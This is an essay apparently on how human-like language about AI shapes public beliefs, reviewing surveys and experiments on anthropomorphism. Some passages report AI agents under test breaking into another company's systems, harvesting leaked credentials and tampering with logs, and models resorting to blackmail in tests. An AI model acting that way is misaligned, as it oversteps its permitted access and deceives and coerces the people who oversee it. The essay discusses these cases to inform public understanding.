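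Writers can also compare AI to something that has no mind. The Greek teachers preferred analogies to human-like stories, and one explained that roots take up water as people drink juice through straws, which involves people but gives the plant no wishes. For an AI agent, a writer might use a satellite navigation system, which calculates another route when a road is closed. Readers would then expect the agent to look for a way around an obstacle without supposing that it is frustrated. But they would underestimate the agent if they relied on this comparison, because the navigation system only chooses among roads on its map, using a method programmers wrote, while an agent may find a solution that nobody knew existed.

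Naming the company alongside the system addresses accountability and takes only a few words, but even critics of human terms can forget to do it. Sinha objects to describing the Hugging Face incident as "sandbox breakouts" and "rogue agency" and offers a plainer account, in which agents bypassed barriers, harvested leaked credentials and tampered with logs. These verbs still describe something pursuing a goal, and Sinha does not mention there that OpenAI was running the agents.

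### One briefing in two versions

Suppose a legislator has a minute to read about that incident before a hearing on rules for testing AI. An aide who wanted above all to hold the legislator's attention might write:

> In July, a gang of AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI. OpenAI had told them not to cheat, but they were desperate to pass. They plotted on a secret message board, broke into another company's computers and covered their tracks. Nobody at OpenAI noticed for days. They may want more than a good mark next time.

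An aide who combined a human comparison with its limits and the company's role might write:

> In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. An AI agent is software that works out its own steps towards a goal. OpenAI's staff had not ordered the break-in and did not know about it for several days. Like students who will do anything to pass an exam, the agents looked for ways around the rules and then altered the records of what they had done. Unlike students, they cannot be held accountable for what they did, and their behaviour is not evidence that they felt anything. OpenAI trained them, ran the test and was responsible for the barriers that failed.

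The first version is livelier and about half as long. It mentions OpenAI, but mainly as the place the agents escaped from, so the legislator might enter the hearing wanting to know what the agents will do next. The second version leads to questions an OpenAI witness could answer, such as who checked the barriers before the test and how soon a company should have to report a break-in. It also keeps the warning that agents may look for ways around a rule, which the plainest accounts leave out.

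The second version also has a weakness, because a legislator who repeats it to a colleague or a reporter will probably remember the students and forget the sentence about the comparison's limits. The aide should therefore choose a comparison that does little harm when repeated alone. "Like students who will do anything to pass" might suggest ambition or fear, but unlike "a gang of AI agents escaped," it reminds listeners that somebody set the exam and should have been watching.

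## What the public believes about how AI works and whether it has a mind

A legislator who thinks ChatGPT looks up stored answers will read "the agents were desperate to pass" differently from one who suspects it has feelings. Surveys give some idea of how common such beliefs are, at least among Americans. They also help separate misconceptions that anthropomorphic language could plausibly have caused from those that must have other causes.

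### How people think a chatbot produces its answer

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults about AI and published the full data. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) uses the data to examine how much people understood. Most knew what chatbots are for, with 86 percent choosing writing and answering questions with text over playing video games, controlling robots or managing spreadsheets.

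Far fewer knew what happens when someone asks ChatGPT a question. Twenty-eight percent gave the answer counted as correct, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. The largest group, 45 percent, said it looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 21 percent said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6 percent said a person in the background writes each answer.

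Someone guessing at random among four options would be right a quarter of the time, so the 28 percent who chose word prediction may include few people who knew the answer. Guessing alone can't explain the 45 percent who chose the database. Regular users did no better, with 27 percent choosing word prediction and 44 percent the database. Using a chatbot gives people little reason to doubt that it looks things up, because typing a question and getting an answer within seconds feels much like using a search engine.

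The mistaken answers about databases and scripts, 66 percent of the total, describe ChatGPT as more mechanical than it is. A database or a script contains only what somebody has put there, while an LLM can produce a sentence that nobody has written before. People made similar mistakes about how AI learns to write. Only 39 percent chose the answer that it read huge amounts of text, while 33 percent thought that programmers wrote rules for writing and 23 percent that people typed in answers to millions of questions.

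People probably base these beliefs on older software, such as search engines and automated phone menus. Headlines about AI that thinks, wants or schemes can't be the main source, because a reader who took them literally would believe nearly the opposite. Removing human terms from the news would therefore leave the most common misconceptions in place unless writers also explained how a model produces text.

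But the survey can't show that few people mistakenly see ChatGPT as human-like, because none of its four answers said that ChatGPT thinks the question over. People who believe it does had to choose another answer, and some may have picked the database because looking up an answer resembles searching one's memory. A verb such as "knows" could even encourage the belief that ChatGPT uses a database, if readers take it to mean that the facts are stored inside.

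The survey asked about one human metaphor, "hallucination". While 51 percent knew it means that the AI makes things up, 21 percent chose "the AI creates images in its mind". A further 18 percent thought it means that the system gets overwhelmed by too many questions, though some of them may have been thinking of an overloaded website. Many of the people who answered wrongly probably guessed the meaning from the word itself, as someone who saw it in a headline would have to. This supports those who asked the Associated Press to drop the word.

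People can know that chatbots get facts wrong without knowing the technical term for it, so Mishra goes too far in concluding that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up. Mishra also suggests that people who think a chatbot looks up answers in a database will trust it too much, because they assume it retrieves verified facts. If so, they underestimate what it can write and overestimate how reliable it is. But this belief doesn't seem to have produced general trust. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 US citizens from 31 March to 2 April and found that 47 percent trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, while 45 percent trusted it not much or not at all.

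### Is "predicting the next word" a full answer?

The answer that the Searchlight survey counted as correct describes the mechanics well, since a chatbot does produce its reply one token at a time. But "guessing" which words "should" come next suggests that the model only estimates how typical writing would continue, which was its task only in the first stage of training. After reinforcement learning on math problems, for instance, the model may give a high probability to a step that tends to lead to the right result, even where most human writers would make a mistake.

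Later training can also change what a model outputs about itself. People who write about their own minds almost always assume they are conscious, so a model that only continued human text might well answer "yes" to "Are you conscious?" In *AI and Consciousness*, Comșa (2026) quotes a March 2026 reply from Google's Gemini 3 Flash that began "The short answer? No." Comșa, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks this reply very likely comes from later training, in which developers steer models towards safe and neutral answers, rather than from genuine self-assessment.

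The database answer is also less wrong than it used to be, because many chatbots can now search the web. Software runs the search and adds the pages it finds to the model's input. The information in the reply may then come from one of those pages, but the model still composes the reply and can misstate the page's contents.

A better survey answer would be that a chatbot builds its reply piece by piece, using patterns learned from human writing and from later training that rewarded some replies over others. The difference matters because people who know only about word prediction may conclude that an LLM can't do anything new. They would answer the Searchlight survey correctly, but might still be as surprised as anyone when an AI agent works around an obstacle on its own.

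### How many people think AI has experiences?

What people say about whether AI has a mind depends heavily on the question they are asked. In 2024 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published a study in which 300 Americans read a short description of ChatGPT and then judged whether it had various mental states. A third believed it had no subjective experience, and the other 67 percent attributed some degree of consciousness to it, according to TrendWatching's *Study finds majority of people attribute consciousness to ChatGPT*. Comșa describes the same result more cautiously, as a majority willing to attribute "some possibility" of consciousness to LLMs.

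The wording got stronger as the result spread. A press release from Colombatto's university, the University of Waterloo, is titled *Is AI conscious? Most people say yes*. It quotes Colombatto as saying that for most of the public, AI consciousness "is already a reality". The website Chip Chick (2024) reported that most people believe AI models have conscious experiences "Just Like Humans". But the 67 percent includes anyone who thinks there is even a remote chance that ChatGPT feels something, and someone who thinks the chance is remote wouldn't agree with any of these statements.

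Questions about "some degree" of consciousness also set a very low bar. Comșa cites a 2023 study by Scott and colleagues in which most participants attributed at least some degree of consciousness to GPT-3 (an early LLM), a voice chatbot and a robot vacuum cleaner. Since most participants said this even of a vacuum cleaner, such questions reveal little about what people think is special about ChatGPT.

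*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) presented the first nationally representative survey results on public views of sentient AI. In 2023, about 20 percent of US adults thought sentient AI already existed. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that people attributed minds to AI significantly more in 2023 than in 2021.

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 US adults, chosen to represent the country, and 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). They asked how likely it was that any AI system at the time had subjective experience, which they defined as being able to "experience the world from a single point of view", with perceptions, such as seeing and hearing, and feelings, such as pleasure and pain. The median answer from the public was 5 percent.

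| What people judged | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether ChatGPT might have some degree of subjective experience | 300 Americans, study published in 2024 | 67% allowed for it |
| Whether sentient AI already exists | US adults, 2023 | About 20% said it does |
| The chance that an AI system has subjective experience now | 825 US adults, May 2024 | Median of 5% |

One person's views could be consistent with all three results. Someone who sees a 5 percent chance that ChatGPT has some experience would allow that it might, but would probably answer no when asked whether sentient AI exists. The questions also cover different systems, and a person may be sure that ChatGPT feels nothing but suspect that a more advanced system does.

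A minority of the public gave very high estimates, which raised the average to 16 percent, about three times the median. AI researchers were similarly divided, with a median of 1 percent and an average of 12 percent.

The two groups' forecasts were also close, and they don't suggest that the public is more credulous than researchers. The public's median estimate of the chance that AI would have subjective experience was 30 percent by 2034 and 60 percent by 2100, while the researchers' medians were 25 and 70 percent. The public thought it more likely that this would never happen, with a median estimate of 25 percent compared with the researchers' 10 percent.

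Even AI researchers' answers depended on the form of the question. Some respondents were asked for the probability by a given year, and others for the year when the probability would reach a given level. Researchers gave a median probability of 70 percent for 2100 when asked the first way, but when asked the second way, they expected it to reach 90 percent by that year. The public's answers differed more, from 60 percent by 2100 to 90 percent by 2075. Respondents who were asked for a year couldn't answer "never", which may have led to earlier dates. Both groups were only about half confident in their forecasts.

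Dreksler and colleagues also asked how people should treat an AI system if they were confident it had subjective experience. Strong majorities of both groups agreed that such a system should be accountable for its actions. People who come to believe that a chatbot has feelings may therefore also think it can be blamed, though the survey did not test this in a real case.

### What people compare AI to

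In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) let people describe AI in their own words, because a survey's answer options can suggest ideas to the people taking it. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked 12,933 Americans, recruited through an online research platform, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" People answered by completing the sentence "AI is like … because …". After removing unusable answers, including 276 that closely resembled ChatGPT's own, the researchers had 11,790 metaphors. They used software to group these by meaning, then refined the groups by hand, ending with 20.

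The most common comparisons were to a tool (10 percent), a brain (10 percent) and a search engine (9 percent), followed by an assistant and a robot (8 percent each). Another 5 percent compared AI to a library or encyclopedia. Including the search engine comparisons, people described AI as a way of finding stored information in about one answer in seven, though nobody had suggested the idea to them. Only 2 percent compared it to a friend, 1 percent to a god and 0.5 percent to a thief.

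People compared AI to humans more often over the period. Metaphors that scored as human-like rose by 34 percent. The warmth that the metaphors implied rose by 41 percent, while the competence they implied fell by 8 percent. Comparisons to a teacher, friend or assistant increased, and those to a computer or search engine declined. The study can't show why. The wording of news and advertising may have played a part, but over the same months companies also released more fluent chatbots and many more people tried them.

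A person can use a human-like metaphor for AI without believing that it has a mind. The researchers scored human-likeness with AnthroScore's pronoun test, which counts "AI is a teacher" as human-like because "he is a teacher" is a far more likely sentence than "it is a teacher". Someone who chose "teacher" only because chatbots explain things would raise the score as much as someone who thinks a chatbot cares about its pupils.

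Cheng and colleagues also measured how much people trusted AI. Age, gender, race, date and use of AI tools explained 12 percent of the variation in trust. Adding the type of metaphor and its human-likeness, warmth and competence raised this to 21 percent. Warmth and competence predicted trust about as well as frequency of use did, and human-likeness predicted it less well. People who compared AI to a brain or a god trusted it more, while those who compared it to a thief trusted it less.

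People who already trust AI may choose warm metaphors, so this link doesn't show that the metaphors cause trust. Groups that gave more human-like metaphors also didn't always trust AI more. Older people gave more human-like metaphors than younger people and trusted AI more, but women and non-binary people gave more human-like metaphors than men and trusted it less.

Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (June 2026) asked 5,119 US adults what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. The most common answer was chatbots, at 29 percent. Eight percent named robots and science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*, 7 percent named images and videos, and 6 percent named generative AI and LLMs. Only 3 percent named search engines, which suggests that people see chatbots as a new technology even though they explain them in terms of older ones.

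These answers suggest that many people now think first of a product they have used or heard about, and relatively few think of a film about killer robots. But about half of the adults in Pew's survey did not use chatbots at all and must rely on what others say about them. The categories included every answer that at least 3 percent of people gave, and AI agents were not among them. A news story about an agent that "went rogue" may therefore be the first description of an agent that many readers see, leaving them without the background to correct it.

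### What people think AI can do

People can also underestimate or overestimate AI's abilities without having any theory of how it works. YouGov's survey in the spring of 2026 asked how AI compares with people who do various things professionally. Each person rated a random 15 of 22 tasks, first as things stood and then as they expected them to be in ten years:

| Task | AI better now | AI worse now | AI better in ten years |
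|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 19% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 24% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 39% | 28% |
| Writing novels | 13% | 51% | 17% |
| Conducting therapy | 10% | 55% | 14% |
| Judging court cases | 10% | 57% | 13% |

Whether AI already beats professionals has no single correct answer, because it depends on which professional and which part of the job. But the public's forecasts are very probably too low, because they imply almost no progress in the next ten years after the progress of the past five. The share of people who thought AI would beat professionals in ten years was barely higher than the share who thought it already did, and for translation it was slightly lower.

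The low scores for therapy, court cases and novels also fit a finding from Dreksler and colleagues. Most of the public thought AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. A majority of AI researchers did not think so for any of the abilities on the list. As AI gets better at such work, someone who believes good therapy requires feelings can respond to a report of a good chatbot therapist by concluding either that the chatbot has feelings or that the report is false. A reporter could warn readers against both conclusions by explaining that a useful reply is evidence of what the system can do but does not show whether it feels anything.

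People rated AI highest on factual questions, where someone who thinks of it as a database would expect it to do well. In a July survey of 1,110 US citizens, YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* (2026) found that 44 percent thought AI was better than humans at questions requiring factual knowledge and 18 percent thought it was worse. For complex reasoning the figures were 33 and 28 percent, and for creativity 25 and 37 percent. People who used AI a lot rated it higher on all three.

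### Mistakes and open questions

Comșa attributes experts' disagreement about AI consciousness to incompatible theories. Computational functionalists hold that mental states depend on what a system does and that the right computation could produce them in a machine. Biological naturalists hold that consciousness depends on features of living things that computation doesn't supply, which would rule out consciousness in current AI. Researchers can check an AI system for mechanisms that theories link to consciousness in humans, but the result could depend on which theory they use.

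Well-known scientists also disagree in public about whether AI is conscious. In May 2026 the biologist Richard Dawkins suggested that the chatbot Claude may be conscious (ScienceAlert, *Is AI Conscious?*, 2026). Comșa thinks agnosticism is the only justified position.

The table groups the beliefs by whether they underestimate AI, overestimate it, or concern a question on which experts disagree. The percentages come from different surveys, so they cannot be used to rank the beliefs by how common they are.

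| Belief | How common among Americans | Why it is mistaken or open |
|---|---|---|
| **Underestimates** | | |
| ChatGPT looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% | The model generates its reply, even when it has searched the web first. The belief may also lead people to overestimate its accuracy. |
| ChatGPT follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% | Nobody writes the replies in advance. |
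| A person writes each of ChatGPT's answers | 6% | Software produces them. |
| Programmers wrote down rules for how AI writes | 33% | Training sets the weights that determine what the model writes. |
| **Overestimates** | | |
| An AI that "hallucinates" creates images in its mind | 21% | The word means that the output is false or made up. |
| AI is like an all-knowing god | About 1% chose a god as their metaphor | Models produce false statements and lack much information. |
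| **Open questions** | | |
| Sentient AI already exists | About 20% in 2023 | Most experts lean against it, but no accepted theory can settle the matter. |
| AI will have subjective experience by 2100 | Median estimate of 60% | AI researchers' median estimate was 70%, with wide disagreement. |
| AI needs subjective experience to work as a therapist or judge | A majority | Most AI researchers did not share this view, but nobody knows what such experience would add to the work. |

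## Does human-like wording change what people believe about AI?

Surveys can measure how many people think sentient AI exists, but not whether something they read gave them the idea. Experiments can test this by randomly assigning people to read different versions of a text. Two recent experiments tested how descriptions of AI affect adults, and their results seem to conflict. In one, researchers removed the human terms from published articles, and readers' opinions about AI were much the same with either version. In the other, people who watched a short video presenting LLMs as companions attributed more of a mind to LLMs.

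### The same articles in two versions

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, recruited 900 people in the United States through an online research platform and analysed the answers of 815. They excluded anyone who had a computing degree, had taken a course in AI, or did badly on a reading test. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading three articles totalling seven or eight pages. Some read about LLMs and others about recommendation systems, the software that suggests products on Amazon or films on Netflix.

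The researchers started from real articles, including a feature from *MIT Technology Review* and OpenAI's announcement of its o1-preview model, and edited each into two versions. To make a text more human-like, they chose verbs that people associate with human activity and made the system the one acting. To make it plainer, they chose verbs such as "produce" instead of "craft" and presented the system as something people use. These are some of the resulting pairs:

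| Human-like version | Plain version |
|---|---|
| "nobody fully understands how they think and make the decisions they do" | "nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them" |
| models suddenly "have an epiphany, as if a lightbulb had switched on" | "accuracy would be consistently low before all of a sudden improving" |
| models "spend more time thinking before they respond" | models "undergo a more in-depth computational process before generating outputs" |
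| recommender systems are "strongly influencing what you buy on Amazon" | "companies use them to strongly influence what you buy on Amazon" |

In the last pair, the plain version names the companies, as critics of human terms recommend. But Bender and Inie would still object to the plain articles, which call the software "artificial intelligence" and mention an "intelligent recommendation system" and a model's "reasoning functions". The experiment therefore compared a lot of human-like wording with a little, rather than with none.

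One edit also changed the meaning. In the human-like article, LLMs use deep learning to understand how words and sentences function together. In the plain article, deep learning "allows developers to understand" this, but that isn't why developers build LLMs. Even careful researchers can make a sentence false by putting people back into it.

A fifth group, of 97 people, read unedited articles about the dangers of AI. The articles were the Center for AI Safety's overview of catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* report on Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of tests in which models resorted to blackmail. This group was a check on the method, because if even these articles changed nobody's mind, the experiment couldn't have detected an effect of wording either.

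The questions produced 13 measures of opinion. People ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by how responsible each was for harms such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. They also judged whether humans might lose control of AI, whether it would match or replace doctors, teachers and other experts, how far testing can make it safe, and whether it is good or bad for society.

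### What a Bayes factor measures

Many experiments report a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect. A high p-value doesn't show that there is no effect, because the study may simply have been too small to find it. Hou and colleagues wanted to tell those two situations apart, so they used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

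BF₁₀ = p(data | H₁) / p(data | H₀)

H₀ is the hypothesis that the wording makes no difference, and H₁ that it makes some difference. A BF₁₀ of 6 means that the data are six times as probable under H₁ as under H₀. Its inverse, BF₀₁, measures the evidence for no difference. By convention, a value above 3 is moderate evidence for the favoured hypothesis, and above 10 is strong evidence. Anything between one-third and 3 is inconclusive.

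To get predictions from H₁, researchers must first specify how large the difference might be. Hou and colleagues used a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one-eighth of the width of the answer scale, or half a point on a five-point scale. Under H₁, the true difference therefore has about a two-thirds chance of being smaller than half a point in either direction.

For example, people's answers to the question about AI's effect on society became slightly more positive between the first survey and the second, whether they had read human-like articles or plain ones. The two groups' changes differed by only about 0.03 of a point. H₀, the hypothesis that the wording made no difference, predicts a difference close to zero. H₁ also gives weight to differences of half a point or more in both directions, so a result this small is less probable under it. BF₀₁ was 8.21, which means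 that the data were about eight times as probable under H₀ as under H₁.

How likely it is that the wording has no effect also depends on what someone believed before seeing this result, so "no effect" isn't necessarily eight times as likely as an effect. A critic who began by thinking an effect was ten times as likely as no effect should still think an effect is slightly more likely.

### Wording against content

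The table gives the main results. The middle column compares human-like with plain wording for both technologies together, and the last column compares people's answers before and after they read about AI's dangers.

| Opinion | Human-like or plain wording | Before and after the danger articles |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the AI system | 7.3 for no difference | Inconclusive |
| Responsibility of the developer | 6.4 for no difference | 3.3 for no change |
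| Responsibility of the user | 6.7 for no difference | 4.8 for no change |
| Loss of human control | 7.1 for no difference | Inconclusive |
| Replacement of people by AI (six questions combined) | 9.2 for no difference | 7.0 for no change |
| Effectiveness of safety testing | 8.0 for no difference | 36.9 for a change |
| AI's effect on society | 8.2 for no difference | 147,324 for a change |

Hou and colleagues found moderate evidence on 12 of 13 measures that the wording made no difference. The result for the other measure, whether AI would equal human teachers, was inconclusive. They found no evidence of an effect on any measure, even when they looked at LLMs and recommendation systems separately. Similarly, in an earlier experiment on 954 people, Inie and colleagues found that human-like descriptions of products did not make people trust them more overall.

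The articles about AI's dangers did change readers' views. Readers rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points.

Fears of losing control of AI may have changed more than the table suggests. To avoid repetition, the researchers used different statements about loss of control in the two surveys, and the later ones were more extreme. One was that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. This is probably why agreement fell in every group. But it fell by only 0.14 points among people who had read about dangers, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 points in the other four groups. All five groups rated the same statements, so this difference suggests that the danger articles did increase fears of losing control.

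The subject of an article seems to have mattered more than its wording. Agreement with the statements about losing control fell by about 0.7 of a point among people who read about recommendation systems, and by about half as much among those who read about LLMs. Readers of the two wordings of the same article never differed by more than 0.12 of a point.

Before reading, the people assigned the human-like LLM articles happened to have a better opinion of AI's effect on society than those assigned the plain ones (2.20 compared with 1.84). Both groups' ratings rose by 0.13 after reading. If the researchers had asked only at the end, they could have mistaken this initial difference for an effect of wording almost as large as that of the danger articles.

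The researchers could still have missed a small effect. They repeated the analysis for each technology with H₁ predicting effects half as large. Only five of the 26 comparisons then favoured no difference, down from 17, and the rest were inconclusive. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a shift of half a point from one sitting, but much weaker evidence against a shift of a tenth of a point. An effect that small could matter if millions of people read such wording every day.

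The people in the experiment may also have been unusually hard to influence. Eighty-nine percent had used a chatbot, compared with about half the adults in Pew's survey. Someone who uses ChatGPT every week can judge it from experience as well as from how it is described.

### Whether readers copy the wording

If people repeat the human terms they read, even a weak influence could spread from one writer to the next. To test whether people repeat them, Hou and colleagues asked participants to describe a pictured conversation between a person and a chatbot, once before reading and once after. They used an LLM to count the human terms in these descriptions. The researchers also checked 100 descriptions by hand, and the LLM had found 92 percent of the terms they found.

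People who read articles about AI's dangers used more human terms afterwards. The Bayes factor in favour of a change was 2,671, far above the threshold for strong evidence. But the articles may not have been the only cause. The picture people saw after reading showed a different conversation from the one they saw before, and it could have prompted more human terms whatever they had read.

The comparison between the two wordings avoids this problem because both groups saw the same pair of pictures. For the LLM articles, it gave strong evidence that the wording made no difference (BF₀₁ = 18.0). For recommendation systems the result was inconclusive, and for both together the evidence weakly favoured no difference (BF₀₁ = 2.9). People who had just read several pages about models that "think" were no more likely to describe a chatbot that way. However, Bender and Inie expect habits of speech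 to spread through persistent use, which half an hour of reading does not test well.

### Videos with different messages

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) varied far more than the verbs used to describe LLMs. They made three videos, each less than five minutes long, with the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and short account of how LLMs learn from data. The rest of each video was based on one of Dennett's three stances. The machine video explained how an LLM generates text, the tool video described the tasks LLMs are suitable for, and the companion video presented LLMs as potential social partners with intentions.

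In November 2024, 470 American adults without specialist knowledge watched one of these videos or none. They then rated how far LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired, on a scale from 1 to 7. A statistical analysis of the answers sorted the capacities into three groups:

| Capacities | After the companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
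| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as knowing and remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, a group that also included free will and self-awareness | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video increased how much viewers attributed a mind to AI, but only for cognitive and emotional capacities. The video mentioned five of the 40 capacities, so some viewers might have been repeating what they had heard. But the effect remained when the researchers excluded those five, which suggests that viewers also drew their own conclusions.

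The overall effect was modest, a difference of 0.36, or 6 percent of the scale's range. Even after the companion video, the average rating for emotional capacities was near the bottom of the scale, so few viewers can have believed that LLMs have feelings.

The machine and tool videos didn't lower mind attribution. Ratings of emotional capacities could hardly have fallen, because they were already near the minimum. Ratings of cognitive capacities had plenty of room to fall, but they barely changed after a lesson on how LLMs generate text. This suggests that a short technical explanation may not stop people from saying that an LLM knows things. Those people aren't necessarily misinformed, because the cognitive group included "doing computations", which LLMs plainly can do, and "knowing things", which experts disagree about.

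People who watched the tool video trusted LLM outputs more than those who watched the companion video (4.77 compared with 4.31 out of 7). The machine and tool videos both made people more confident that they could get an LLM to do what they wanted. The video that raised mind attribution most did not produce the most trust, although critics of describing AI in human terms warn that seeing a mind in a system leads people to trust it too much.

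Chen and colleagues ran a second study with 604 people in August 2025, using ten of the original 40 capacities. The companion video had about the same effect as before. Ratings of cognitive capacities on those ten items fell from 5.58 to 5.22 in the nine months between the studies, although the models had improved. The researchers suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology.

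### Relying on the answers

The second study also tested whether the videos changed what people did. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictitious LLM called Theta. One question was whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. The researchers had prepared Theta's replies in advance with GPT-4o.

Half of Theta's replies were correct. Separately, half contained a contradiction, such as a claim that diving at Port Royal is possible followed by a claim that scuba diving in the area is completely banned. The researchers measured reliance by how often a person's final answer matched Theta's.

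The videos made almost no difference overall:

| Video | Share of answers that matched Theta's |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

Chance alone could easily produce these differences. The consistency of the replies mattered much more. People agreed with 85 percent of the consistent replies and 62 percent of the self-contradictory ones. They couldn't tell which replies were correct, and agreed slightly more often with the wrong ones, perhaps because those fitted what they already believed.

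The machine video's one effect was to make viewers more sensitive to contradictions. They agreed with 87 percent of consistent replies but only 57 percent of inconsistent ones. Learning how an LLM produces text may make it easier to believe that the text makes no sense. This caution wouldn't necessarily have improved viewers' scores, because Theta's contradictory replies were as likely to be right as its consistent ones. It would be more useful with a real chatbot if that chatbot's contradictory replies were more often wrong.

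Using Theta also seems to have weakened the message of the companion video. People who rated LLMs right after the video scored their cognitive capacities 5.83 on average, compared with 5.41 among those who first worked through the eight questions with Theta. Ratings dropped similarly among people who watched the tool video. Theta contradicted itself much more often than a current chatbot would, so a good chatbot might have weakened the companion video's message less, or even strengthened it.

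### How both results can be right

Hou and colleagues changed the wording of each article while trying to keep its content the same, whereas Chen and colleagues changed the content. Their companion video told viewers, in effect, that an LLM can be a social partner with intentions, and viewers who then rated LLMs higher on having intentions had partly accepted what they were told. Such a claim could raise mind attribution even if the narrator used dry language.

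The studies also measured different beliefs. Hou and colleagues asked about responsibility, jobs, safety and society, but not whether AI can think or feel. A reader could come to believe that an LLM understands language without changing their mind about whether it will replace teachers. The picture-book experiments found a similar split between children's beliefs about animals' minds and their learning of facts.

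A difference in sensitivity is a less likely explanation. Chen and colleagues' first study found a shift equal to 6 percent of the scale, which would be about a quarter of a point on one of Hou and colleagues' five-point questions. Hou and colleagues' sample was probably large enough to detect a shift of that size on the question about AI's effect on society, where they found a difference of about 0.03 points.

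Neither experiment tested whether human-like wording alone makes people attribute a mind to AI, the claim that critics of human terms care about most. Hou and colleagues isolated the effect of wording but didn't measure mind attribution. Chen and colleagues did measure it, but their experiment couldn't separate the effect of wording from that of other factors.

### A change of name

An earlier pair of experiments came closer to testing this by changing a single term. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) gave each of 397 people, most of them British, one of ten names for a system that makes or supports decisions, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model". People then rated how well statements such as "has intentions" fitted the system.

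Participants saw more human traits in "artificial intelligence" than in most of the other names, especially "computer" and "computer program". The choice of name explained 14 percent of the variation in these ratings. This supports Bender and Inie's objection to the term "artificial intelligence" itself. It also shows a limit of Hou and colleagues' experiment, since their plain articles used that term throughout and so may have kept the most influential human-like wording.

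However, the participants in Langer and colleagues' study had only the name to judge by. The name may have less influence on someone who reads seven pages about how a system works. The study also took place before ChatGPT's release, when "artificial intelligence" would have reminded fewer people of a product they had used.

Seeing more human traits in a system did not mean thinking it more capable. When the same people compared the system with a human at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather and diagnosing mental illness, its name made no significant difference to their answers. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison itself may be the reason, because people who are thinking about whether a human would do better may take every name to mean "not a human".

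In their second experiment, 622 people read about a workplace where either a manager or a system assigned tasks or evaluated employees. Overall, they rated "an algorithm" as fairer and more trustworthy than "artificial intelligence" making the same decision, so they trusted the system less when it had the more human-like name. Ratings also depended on the task. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings of any system for evaluating employees and the worst for assigning work.

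The name also affected whether the researchers could reproduce an earlier finding. Lee had found that people trusted an algorithm about as much as a manager to assign work. Langer and colleagues got the same result when they called the system a "computer program" or "robot", but people trusted it less than the manager when it was called "artificial intelligence" or an "algorithm". Researchers who compare studies of public attitudes to AI should therefore check what each study called the system, since two studies may disagree only because they used different names.

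### A human voice

Designing an AI system to seem human may affect people's beliefs about it more than describing it in human terms. Chen and colleagues note that people generally credit AI systems with more human-like abilities when the systems are designed to behave like humans, such as by being polite, or to look like them.

Michelle Cohn and colleagues tested two such features in *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024). In their experiment, 2,165 Americans used a simulated LLM that displayed its replies as text, with or without reading them aloud, and called itself either "I" or "the system". The voice made the system seem more human-like, and people rated its information as more accurate. The word "I" also raised accuracy ratings and made the information seem less risky, but only for one of the topics.

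A chatbot's voice and its use of "I" are both anthropomorphic design, but the pronoun, which is also a matter of wording, had the less consistent effect. This may be because a listener hears the voice continuously, while a reader can easily miss "I" in a paragraph of useful information. A newsroom that removes human terms from its articles does not change the chatbot's voice, and many readers will hear that voice more often than they read about AI.

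| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Did the system seem more human-like? | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | The wording of the same articles | They did not ask | No clear effect on any of 13 opinions |
| Langer and colleagues | The system's name | Yes, for "artificial intelligence" | Changes in trust and fairness, but not in judged ability |
| Chen and colleagues | The message of a video | Yes, for the companion video | More caution about contradictory replies after the machine video |
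| Cohn and colleagues | The system's voice and pronoun | Yes, for the voice | Higher ratings of accuracy |

These experiments used different questions and different people, so the table can't show which kind of change has the largest effect.

### What would settle the question

None of the four experiments tested whether human terms leave people knowing less about how AI works, a claim central to the critics' case. Hou and colleagues came close when they asked everyone nine questions about the articles, but they used the scores to remove careless readers. Their final analysis left out 38 of the 200 people who were given the plain LLM articles and 25 of the 200 who were given the human-like ones. That gap could be due to chance, or the plain articles could have been harder to follow. Comparing the two groups' scores would be a simple way to find out.

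An experiment that varied wording and message separately could settle which one affects what readers believe about AI. Researchers would write four versions of each article. Two would present the system as a companion or colleague and two as a machine, and one of each pair would use human terms while the other avoided them. If presenting the system as a companion or colleague led readers to attribute more mental abilities to it, and the wording made no difference, writers should worry less about words like "thinks" and more about what they claim. If human terms had an effect even in the articles about a machine, critics would be right that the words themselves matter.

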